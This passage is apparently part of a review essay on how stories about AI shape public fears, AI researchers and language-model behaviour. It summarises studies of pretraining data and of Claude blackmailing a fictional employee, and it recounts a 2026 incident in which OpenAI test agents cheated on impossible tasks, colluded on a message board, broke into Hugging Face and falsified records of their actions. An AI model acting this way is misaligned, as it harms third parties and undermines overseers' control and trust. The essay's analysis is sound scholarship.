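These studies cannot establish a trend, because each team asked different questions of a different kind of sample. But they make it unlikely that contact with real AI has simply removed people's fears. Cave and colleagues found that the public was worried when most people had only heard about AI. Britons were still worried two years after ChatGPT's release, and loss of control, the oldest theme in films about AI, was still prominent among Americans' fears in 2025.

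People now have reasons besides fiction to worry about control. They can see how capable the systems are, and they have heard well-known scientists warn about them. An American who named that fear in 2025 could have got it from *The Terminator*, a news report or a chatbot that ignored an instruction. A poll that records only the fear does not show where it came from, so it cannot establish that fiction is still the main influence.

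Vicsek and Pinter have the most direct evidence on whether experience is replacing fiction as a source of ideas about AI, because they interviewed half of their students before ChatGPT was released and half afterwards. In 2021 and 2022, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. In 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair decisions. The earlier group often assumed that machines could not be truly creative, while some of the later group worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

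The two groups consisted of different students, and Vicsek and Pinter describe the shift without quantifying it. Still, the shift is plausible and fits the experimental results. *Robot and Frank* gave people a clearer idea of care robots, which few of them could have encountered in real life. Someone who uses a chatbot every day already knows what it does, so a film has less to add.

For everyday questions, such as whether AI gives good advice or threatens a particular job, experience has therefore probably become more important than fiction. Experience is a poorer guide to whether much more powerful systems would stay under human control, because nobody has lived with such systems yet. Using AI may also make the old stories more convincing. Some students in the later interviews thought ChatGPT had shown that the films exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could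 already talk so well.

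## Whether stories influence AI researchers and AI systems

The Cambridge team expected stories to affect AI through the people who build it as well as through the public. A film could affect AI by sending one gifted teenager into robotics or giving a laboratory a new goal, even if it changed too few viewers' opinions to show up in a survey.

### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*. They identified six areas in which literature plays a part: career choice, research focus, the sense of community among researchers, ethical thinking, science communication, and ideas about the societies that AI might produce.

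In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, Dillon (2022) reports that one interviewee named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, rather like Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in those stories. The examples of stories changing the research itself are more modest. A researcher in network technology said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had influenced his team's work, but it only made them think about a cooler interface and gave them no research ideas. Another researcher, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

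On ethics, one interviewee found Andrei Tarkovsky's films more useful than philosophy for thinking about minds, and another said *Madame Bovary* had made them more self-critical. When the researchers discussed the future, they mostly mentioned science fiction, such as Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, though one suggested the Bloomsbury group, the circle of writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for life without work.

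The project's claim was about stories of AI, but Christie and Flaubert did not write about intelligent machines. Part of what Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found is therefore the influence of literature in general.

Those stories came up most clearly in science communication. Many interviewees felt they had to know *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* because their audiences did. They used the stories as examples, or as a starting point for explaining how real AI differs. This is probably the most reliable of the six findings, because researchers know which stories they mention in their talks, whereas a roboticist who loved Asimov as a child cannot know whether they would have chosen another career without him.

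Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists and how it feels to the person, but not how common it is. Everyone in the study had become an AI researcher, so Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard could not find people whom stories had put off the field. Two communal areas at a major British AI centre are named after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon thought that such shared reading might bring some people together and exclude others, especially if the favourite authors are mostly white men from Britain and America. Testing this would require interviews with people who left the field or never entered it.

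Dillon was also sceptical of the best-known examples of science fiction inspiring technology. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in his fiction, which people often credit for the idea. His fictional space elevator did influence a researcher's work. It inspired Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design a pulley for lifting things into space, but they failed.

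The large survey that the Royal Society called for in 2018 would have covered most of the same six areas. The team wrote that the survey "would evidence the influence" of science fiction, as if they already knew the result, and described that influence as "significant and distributed" based on qualitative research from the third workshop. Beth Singler went further in an article from the University of Cambridge, saying that the dominance of stories by and for young white men "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". In August 2022, Dillon still wrote that the six areas needed testing by further qualitative and quantitative research. Nobody seems to have carried out the survey since, so it remains unknown how many researchers have been influenced by stories, or how much.

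### Myth and fiction in the history of AI

Historians have an advantage over interviewers because a scientist's books and papers may record an influence at the time it happened. The 2018 report mentioned unpublished work of this kind on the literary influences behind Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work.

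*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) collects many more examples, of widely varying quality. The best documented concerns Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1964 book, Wiener gave an early statement of the value alignment problem, warning that learning machines would be as literal-minded as the magic in old tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener imagined a machine playing a war game. If its programmers define victory without requiring their own side to survive, the machine may win by sacrificing everyone.

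Wiener named the tales himself, so he clearly drew on them for the argument. But he may have got the idea from engineering and used the tales to explain it, since anyone who works with automatic machines soon notices that they follow instructions literally. Comparing computers with magic also did not always lead to his conclusion. Allen Newell, who helped write two of the earliest AI programs, saw computers as a technology of enchantment too, but he thought such warnings were exaggerated and hoped that computers would help to build "an enchanted land".

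The evidence is much thinner for the golem, the clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. Musa Giuliano retells a story in which Minsky and two younger researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joel Moses and Gerry Sussman, had each heard from his grandfather that he was descended from the rabbi. In the story, Moses and Sussman had also learned the spell for waking the golem, and their versions matched when they wrote them down separately. Musa Giuliano calls the story highly dubious and possibly a practical joke. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of early AI, did hear from several researchers that their families claimed descent from the rabbi, but they doubted that the belief had influenced them much. These anecdotes do not show that the legend changed anyone's research, though Musa Giuliano may be right that the golem's role in the shared cultural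 understanding of AI is "undeniably significant".

The evidence that Asimov influenced Minsky falls somewhere between the two. Musa Giuliano quotes Minsky as saying that after Asimov's story "Runaround" appeared in 1942, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". The account is specific and first-hand, but it comes from a newspaper article celebrating Asimov fifty years later. Influence also went the other way. Minsky co-wrote the thriller *The Turing Option*, and John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, wrote a short story about a robot and a baby.

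### From training text to behaviour

Stories can now affect AI without first influencing a researcher, because developers train language models on text that includes stories. Dillon partly foresaw this in the University of Cambridge article that accompanied the 2018 report. She asked, "Who is telling AI its narratives?" and said that more diverse stories could feed into the "language and data" behind AI systems. She was concerned about prejudice, and one of her examples was a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and sexist tweets in 2016. She did not suggest that stories about rebellious machines could make a machine more likely to rebel.

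That idea depends on how developers make a language model. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The text includes novels and film summaries, as well as news reports and technical papers about the dangers of AI. To predict how a passage about an AI continues, the model has to learn what AIs in such passages tend to do.

At this stage the model can continue a text in anyone's voice. If a user tells it that it is an AI assistant, it writes what its training text makes likely for such a character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this starting tendency an "alignment prior", meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a model draws when it plays a particular role. Aligned behaviour is roughly what the developers intended, and misaligned behaviour includes deceiving them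 or resisting shutdown.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. This removes much of the bad behaviour, but no set of examples covers every situation, so the model may fall back on what it learned earlier when it meets an unfamiliar one. It may then write an alarming paragraph or, if it has access to an email account, send a threat.

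In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner wrote about this danger, which he called "self-fulfilling misalignment". The worry is that when developers train models on writing about AIs that deceive their makers, the models become more likely to deceive.

### Models trained with and without writing about AI

Almost everyone has heard stories about machines turning on their makers, but researchers can train a language model on text that leaves such stories out.

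Tice and colleagues compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first version used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, discarding 9.3% of the main training text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% more text, which other AI models had written. These extra documents showed AIs behaving badly for one version and behaving well for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

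The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one, adapted from a scenario by safety advocates, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The extra documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not the situations in those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

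| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed news and technical papers along with fiction, so the result does not show that stories are the cause. It also removed favourable and neutral writing about AI.

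Adding more bad examples had surprisingly little effect. It raised the score from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and did not raise it on the second. Both figures are close to the 50% that a model choosing at random would score. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations that the added documents had not covered. They also worked better than removing writing about AI altogether. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained very few examples of an AI facing a high-stakes choice, while many of the added documents showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

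The researchers then gave the models further training of the kind that developers give to assistants. When also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the initial training included many examples of it. In other runs, they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, and some of the harm survived the further training. These results do not fit a simple rule that frightening writing produces dangerous AI.

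The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two written options instead of acting. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each version and measure how much the results vary by chance. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

### Whether fiction has a special effect

Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, using two collections. One contained 5,219 texts based on old novels and stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a "happy and steadfast AI companion". The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. Neither worked nearly as well as the more direct documents, which had the advantage of closely resembling the test questions. Much of the text in stories also describes scenery and other characters, and these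 stories rarely showed an AI making the kind of high-stakes decision that the questions were about.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent behaviour that had appeared in a test the year before. In that test, Claude reads a fictional organisation's emails and learns that Kyle, an employee who is having an affair, is about to wipe it. Earlier versions of Claude often threatened to expose him.

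Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test gave Claude tools to use. Without relevant training, they argue, Claude treated the situation as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They found some support for this in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, where the model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. The safety training seemed to have linked good behaviour to the character of Claude more than to AIs in general.

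Researchers tried to change what a model expected of other AIs by training it on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. A language model wrote the stories, which were not specifically about blackmail, and many showed only difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Training on a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted after later reinforcement learning.

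Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Another of their experiments suggests that reasons matter. When they trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptation, Claude's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Those examples were not stories, however, and the most efficient training material they found wasn't fiction either, but a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so good explanations may matter more than fiction as such.

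This could also be why Anthropic's stories worked better than the ones Tice and colleagues used. But Anthropic used more capable models and different tests, so comparing the two studies does not show what makes a story effective. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure whether their stories needed to show good mental health, as many did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

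Anthropic has been less cautious in public about where the blackmail came from. The Next Web (2026) quoted its researchers as saying they believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the technical article, Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, and adding good stories could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A better test would remove fiction about AI from a model's training text, keep the news and research papers, and see whether the model behaved differently.

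This work on how stories could shape a model's conduct seems to have arisen separately from the Cambridge project, among people trying to understand why language models behave as they do. Tice and colleagues cite nothing by the narratives team, although one of the two lead authors was at the University of Cambridge. They credit essays by Turner, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and two writers who use the names nostalgebraist and Janus. Kutasov and colleagues do not mention the Cambridge research in their article either.

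## The project's advice, and whether frightening stories distract from present harms

The Cambridge team gave advice on how to talk about AI before researchers had run most of the experiments on how stories affect people. They wrote the last part of the Royal Society's 2018 report for "practitioners", meaning anyone who creates or uses stories about AI at work, from journalists and artists to research scientists. They thought it neither possible nor desirable to control what the public says about AI. They made three recommendations, drawing on public arguments over three earlier technologies. They also warned that frightening stories could draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do, and people still argue about that warning.

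### Lessons from three earlier technologies

In the team's account of nuclear power, the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki inspired hope as well as dread. Some people thought a technology that had won a war could now transform peacetime, and promises such as Lewis Strauss's "too cheap to meter" led them to expect rapid progress. Progress was slower than they expected, which affected what governments and companies invested in. The team concluded that the main parties to a debate about a technology should agree on several credible scenarios and discuss them with the public.

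The report also concludes that "narratives of extreme fear can have potentially beneficial outcomes", because fear can make researchers and regulators attend to safety early. This is its most surprising lesson, since it otherwise treats exaggerated fear as a problem. Its evidence is the workshop participants' comment about the nuclear industry's safety culture. But engineers had other reasons to be careful. Atomic bombs had already shown how destructive nuclear physics could be, and the 1957 Windscale accident showed that reactors could fail. Communicators also can't learn from the nuclear case which fears are useful. Perhaps the useful fears are the ones that turn out to be accurate, but nobody can identify those in advance while a technology's dangers are still in dispute.

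Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops promised rice with added vitamin A for malnourished people, and drought-resistant plants. Their opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit. The debate extended to corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. The team concluded that a technology can become a "lightning rod" for wider concerns, which draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits. They also concluded that people judge a technology by who gains from it and who bears the risk. These two lessons conflict, because a concern about corporate power could also be about an actual cost of the crop, such as farmers having to buy their seed from one company every year.

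The team drew a lesson about wording from the climate debate, where phrases that scientists use carefully, such as "low confidence" and "unlikely", meant different things to different audiences and became mixed up with the question of whether to trust scientists at all. The team recommended clear models that show the uncertainties, the alternative futures and what different actions would achieve. The climate example is hard to reconcile with the rest of their advice, because they regretted that people pay too little attention to the distant danger of climate change but worried that people were paying too much to distant dangers from AI.

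All eight speakers at the workshop on these technologies worked at universities, and a campaigner against GM crops would probably have described that controversy differently. The organisers also chose three famous controversies and no technology that was introduced without controversy despite alarming stories, so they could not tell how often such stories matter. The Royal Society's *How we talk about AI and why it matters*, a set of notes from a later workshop, nevertheless repeats some of the lessons almost word for word.

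### The three recommendations

The team's first recommendation was to convey uncertainty. They asked communicators to consider how confident anyone can be about each kind of AI over each period, and to tell stories that excite people without adding to the hype. AI researchers had particular reason to listen, because their field had already gone through several waves of hype and disappointment. The nuclear case supports the warning against over-promising, since critics quoted Strauss for decades. But it doesn't show that admitting uncertainty works better, and the climate case suggests that audiences can misread such admissions.

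The team did not follow this advice in their own most important forecast. They wrote that many stories deal with things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality", but gave no source or level of confidence. Elsewhere in the report they were more careful, writing that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all".

The team also recommended a wider range of stories and storytellers. They suggested replacing the humanoid robot with comparisons to ant and bee colonies, or to companies, which can be said to have a collective intelligence. They thought everyday uses of AI could make good stories too. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gives the examples of systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and help the emergency services respond to floods. The team pointed to existing networks, such as Women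 in Machine Learning and Black in AI, as a way to bring in new storytellers.

Some evidence suggests that pictures matter. In an experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, people supported AI most when they saw friendly robots with a hopeful text. But supporting AI more does not mean understanding it better, and no study in the 2018 report tested whether hearing more varied stories leads to a better-informed debate.

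The third recommendation, to create spaces for dialogue, was about how people make stories rather than what the stories contain. The team wanted members of the public to discuss AI with researchers, as they had in the Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning. Other examples included citizens' juries on automated decisions and a lecture series called "You and AI", both of which DeepMind supported. The team also wanted large research programmes to set aside money for such work.

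This recommendation had the best evidence behind it, because dialogues had already shown that people judge AI by its application and want to know why someone is developing it and who will benefit. That helps scientists understand the public, but it doesn't show that a few hundred people talking in meeting rooms can change the stories everyone else hears. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how opinions about the danger shifted among the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. However, the audience had chosen to come, and their opinions may have changed because they understood the subject better or just because the speaker was persuasive.

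### The argument about false fears

The team warns that exciting stories about AI distract from present harms because people have limited attention and ignore dull stories when exciting ones are available. A robot revolt makes a more exciting story than unreliable digital infrastructure, biased decisions or the gradual loss of privacy, even though machine learning was already raising these problems in 2018. As films and newspapers dwell more on implausible machines, the public hears less about real ones. Even a serious subject such as the future of work becomes distorted when people discuss only robots replacing workers and overlook how new kinds of business change jobs. The team believes the same false fears lead to stifling or needless regulation.

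The report is less definite about how fear affects research funding. Its main text attributes misdirected funding to hype, not fear. Only the summary links exaggerated fears to funding, and it mentions exaggerated expectations in the same sentence.

Others had made the argument before the project began. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One academic whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 said that the wonderful stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists later supporters of the argument, including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. A House of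 Lords committee also heard the argument while the project's workshops were under way.

The argument that frightening stories distract from present harms depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feared systems are so far off that worrying about them now is a waste, and the second is that attention to one danger takes attention from another. If people can worry about extinction and biased software at once, a false fear does them little harm. If the danger is real and near, some loss of attention to other problems may be justified.

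In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replied with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, the Cambridge team could not call a fear false just because the machine it concerned did not exist yet.

### Headlines about extinction

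The best test of whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about AI's present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three survey experiments conducted between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

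Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI causing a catastrophe, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

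The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results would look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values allow for this.

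| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
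| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If frightening headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. That result only just missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment, so it shouldn't be ignored, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Judging from its p-value, Study 3's result would be hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

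Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which looked for ways to mobilise the public over AI, reached a similar conclusion. It advised against leading with extinction because such messages had not built a movement.

The experiments' reliance on rating scales seriously limits what they can show about distraction, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has a limited number of days. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the published analysis of distraction uses only the ratings. Participants also read just a few headlines, once. They came from an online panel, and most had probably already heard that AI might cause human extinction,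 since the warning that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023 was widely reported. If years of such news had already distracted them, the experiments would not detect it by showing them five more headlines.

Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which doesn't rule out that this sometimes happens.

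Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments, and most replies have been about what the result means. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, welcomed the result as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one aspect of AI tend to worry about others. The writer objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" on social media, but said it at least showed she wasn't biased towards the finding. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an earlier post on a forum popular with safety advocates, had also concluded that growing concern about existential risk had probably not displaced concern about present harms.

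*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, still calls the question contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's evidence counts against distraction in individuals, but doesn't accept that this settles what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The Cambridge team's warning was partly about institutions such as research funders and regulators. A direct test would compare how much money research funders, or how many hours legislators, devote to present harms and to extinction risk before and after a surge of news about extinction.

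### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, soon argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of worries belong together. They described one community of researchers working on immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another working on the possibility of AI with superhuman abilities, and called the divide between them a mistake.

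They gave each side a reason to read the other's work. Those who worry about the distant future should care about the present, because the policies, collaborations and research directions that people choose now could affect how more powerful systems turn out. For example, a law that lets outsiders inspect hiring software also creates trained inspectors, whom a government would need if it had to inspect something more dangerous. Those who work on present harms could use the other group's experience of forecasting and planning for emergencies.

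The article does not quite contradict the 2018 report, because two research fields can help each other even while headlines about them compete for readers. But if the fields are so closely connected, frightening stories might also bring money and talent to work that reduces present harms, a possibility the report did not discuss.

Later writers developed the idea. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) showed that researchers used "long-term" to mean different things, including very advanced systems, events far in the future and lasting consequences. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas borrowed the legal concept of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. They proposed that the two camps work together on selected projects without first settling which danger is worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*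 (2022) argued that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely by worsening dangers unrelated to superintelligence. For instance, a society divided by disinformation might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly.

Experts' concerns don't divide neatly into present harms and future dangers either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied just behind. A cyberattack by an AI system could count as either a present harm or a future danger, and one occurred within months.

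### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents, which can carry out long series of actions without waiting for a person to approve each one, were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

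OpenAI then invited in METR, which tests what AI systems can do and how they behave. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

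Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

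METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove confidential information, although METR reported no important removals beyond those it marked in the text. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that, while editing, it had considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, so the basic facts do not depend on METR alone.

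The break-in is strong evidence against the 2018 team's view that such stories were decades or centuries from reality. Less than eight years later, hundreds of AI agents had left a test environment, cooperated on a plan nobody gave them and tampered with the evidence, all without their developer's knowledge. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a technology journalist called details of OpenAI's problems "the stuff of sci-fi". Agents had also become more capable. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that they could complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

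Much of the familiar story was still missing, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) pointed out that the agents did not copy themselves to other computers, so OpenAI could still turn them off. They were trying to pass a test, not to harm anyone. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. None of the agents had a body. The team had been right that the Terminator was a misleading picture of AI, and the ant colony they suggested instead fits the break-in much better, though it isn't more reassuring.

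One break-in does not show that AI will cause human extinction, either. Five months earlier, Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) had presented a review of 81 academic papers on that danger, in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might come. The break-in shows that AI agents can get past their developers' controls. That is a smaller claim and does not make those calculations any better, but it is enough to undermine the project team's worry that officials would waste time on rules nobody needed. Containment rules written in 2018 would have been early but useful. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

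### The distraction argument after the break-in

Critics of AI risk can no longer easily say that loss of control is too distant to discuss. Their best argument now is that the way people talk about loss of control protects the companies responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the most detail in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it suggests that machines made the important decisions, when people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards.

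They support this with a timeline drawn mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut anything down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July it confirmed that its models were involved. It took three more days to shut down the research models, and it found a last one still running on 29 July.

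Nguyen and colleagues call these conventional safeguard failures for which companies can be held accountable. They argue that if investigators begin by asking why the models behaved as they did, the company can present the attack as novel and unforeseeable.

This version of the argument is much stronger than the one in the 2018 report. It is about who gets the blame for something that has already happened, so it doesn't require the danger to be far away. It also doesn't depend on people having a fixed amount of attention, so Hoes and Gilardi's results don't refute it. The terms of METR's investigation give it some support. Outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour, but their remit didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own inquiry. The public has had to rely largely on the company for information about its managers' conduct.

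Other critics argue more broadly that fear of AI draws attention away from corporations. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how governments should control it. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argues that the press is so interested in doomsday that it neglects a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. What people consider a distraction depends on which issue they already think is the real one. The Cambridge team, for example, had the opposite concern about the forty-year debate over GM crops, in which it thought anger at corporations had drawn attention away from the technology's risks.

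Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* reports that the Associated Press warned journalists in September 2026 against describing AI as if it were human. The AP advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. The Cambridge team gave similar advice eight years earlier. It is good advice for writing about the break-in, and a reporter who follows it can still tell readers that the agents falsified records.

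The critics' prediction that alarming language weakens accountability is their weakest point. By their own account, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI by November 2026, even though talk of rogue agents was everywhere. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said its inquiry would cover both the hacking and the existential risk of OpenAI's products. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, complains that predictions of doom help AI companies raise money and avoid responsibility, but concedes that the latest wave has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, reached the opposite conclusion to Stoller's, arguing that readers should be afraid and demand aggressive regulation.

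Blaming managers also doesn't remove the need to understand the machines. To prevent another attack, OpenAI has to know why its staff let the tests continue and why agents given impossible tasks cheated on such a scale. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI eventually turned them off, but it hardly controlled them during the week when it didn't know what they were doing.

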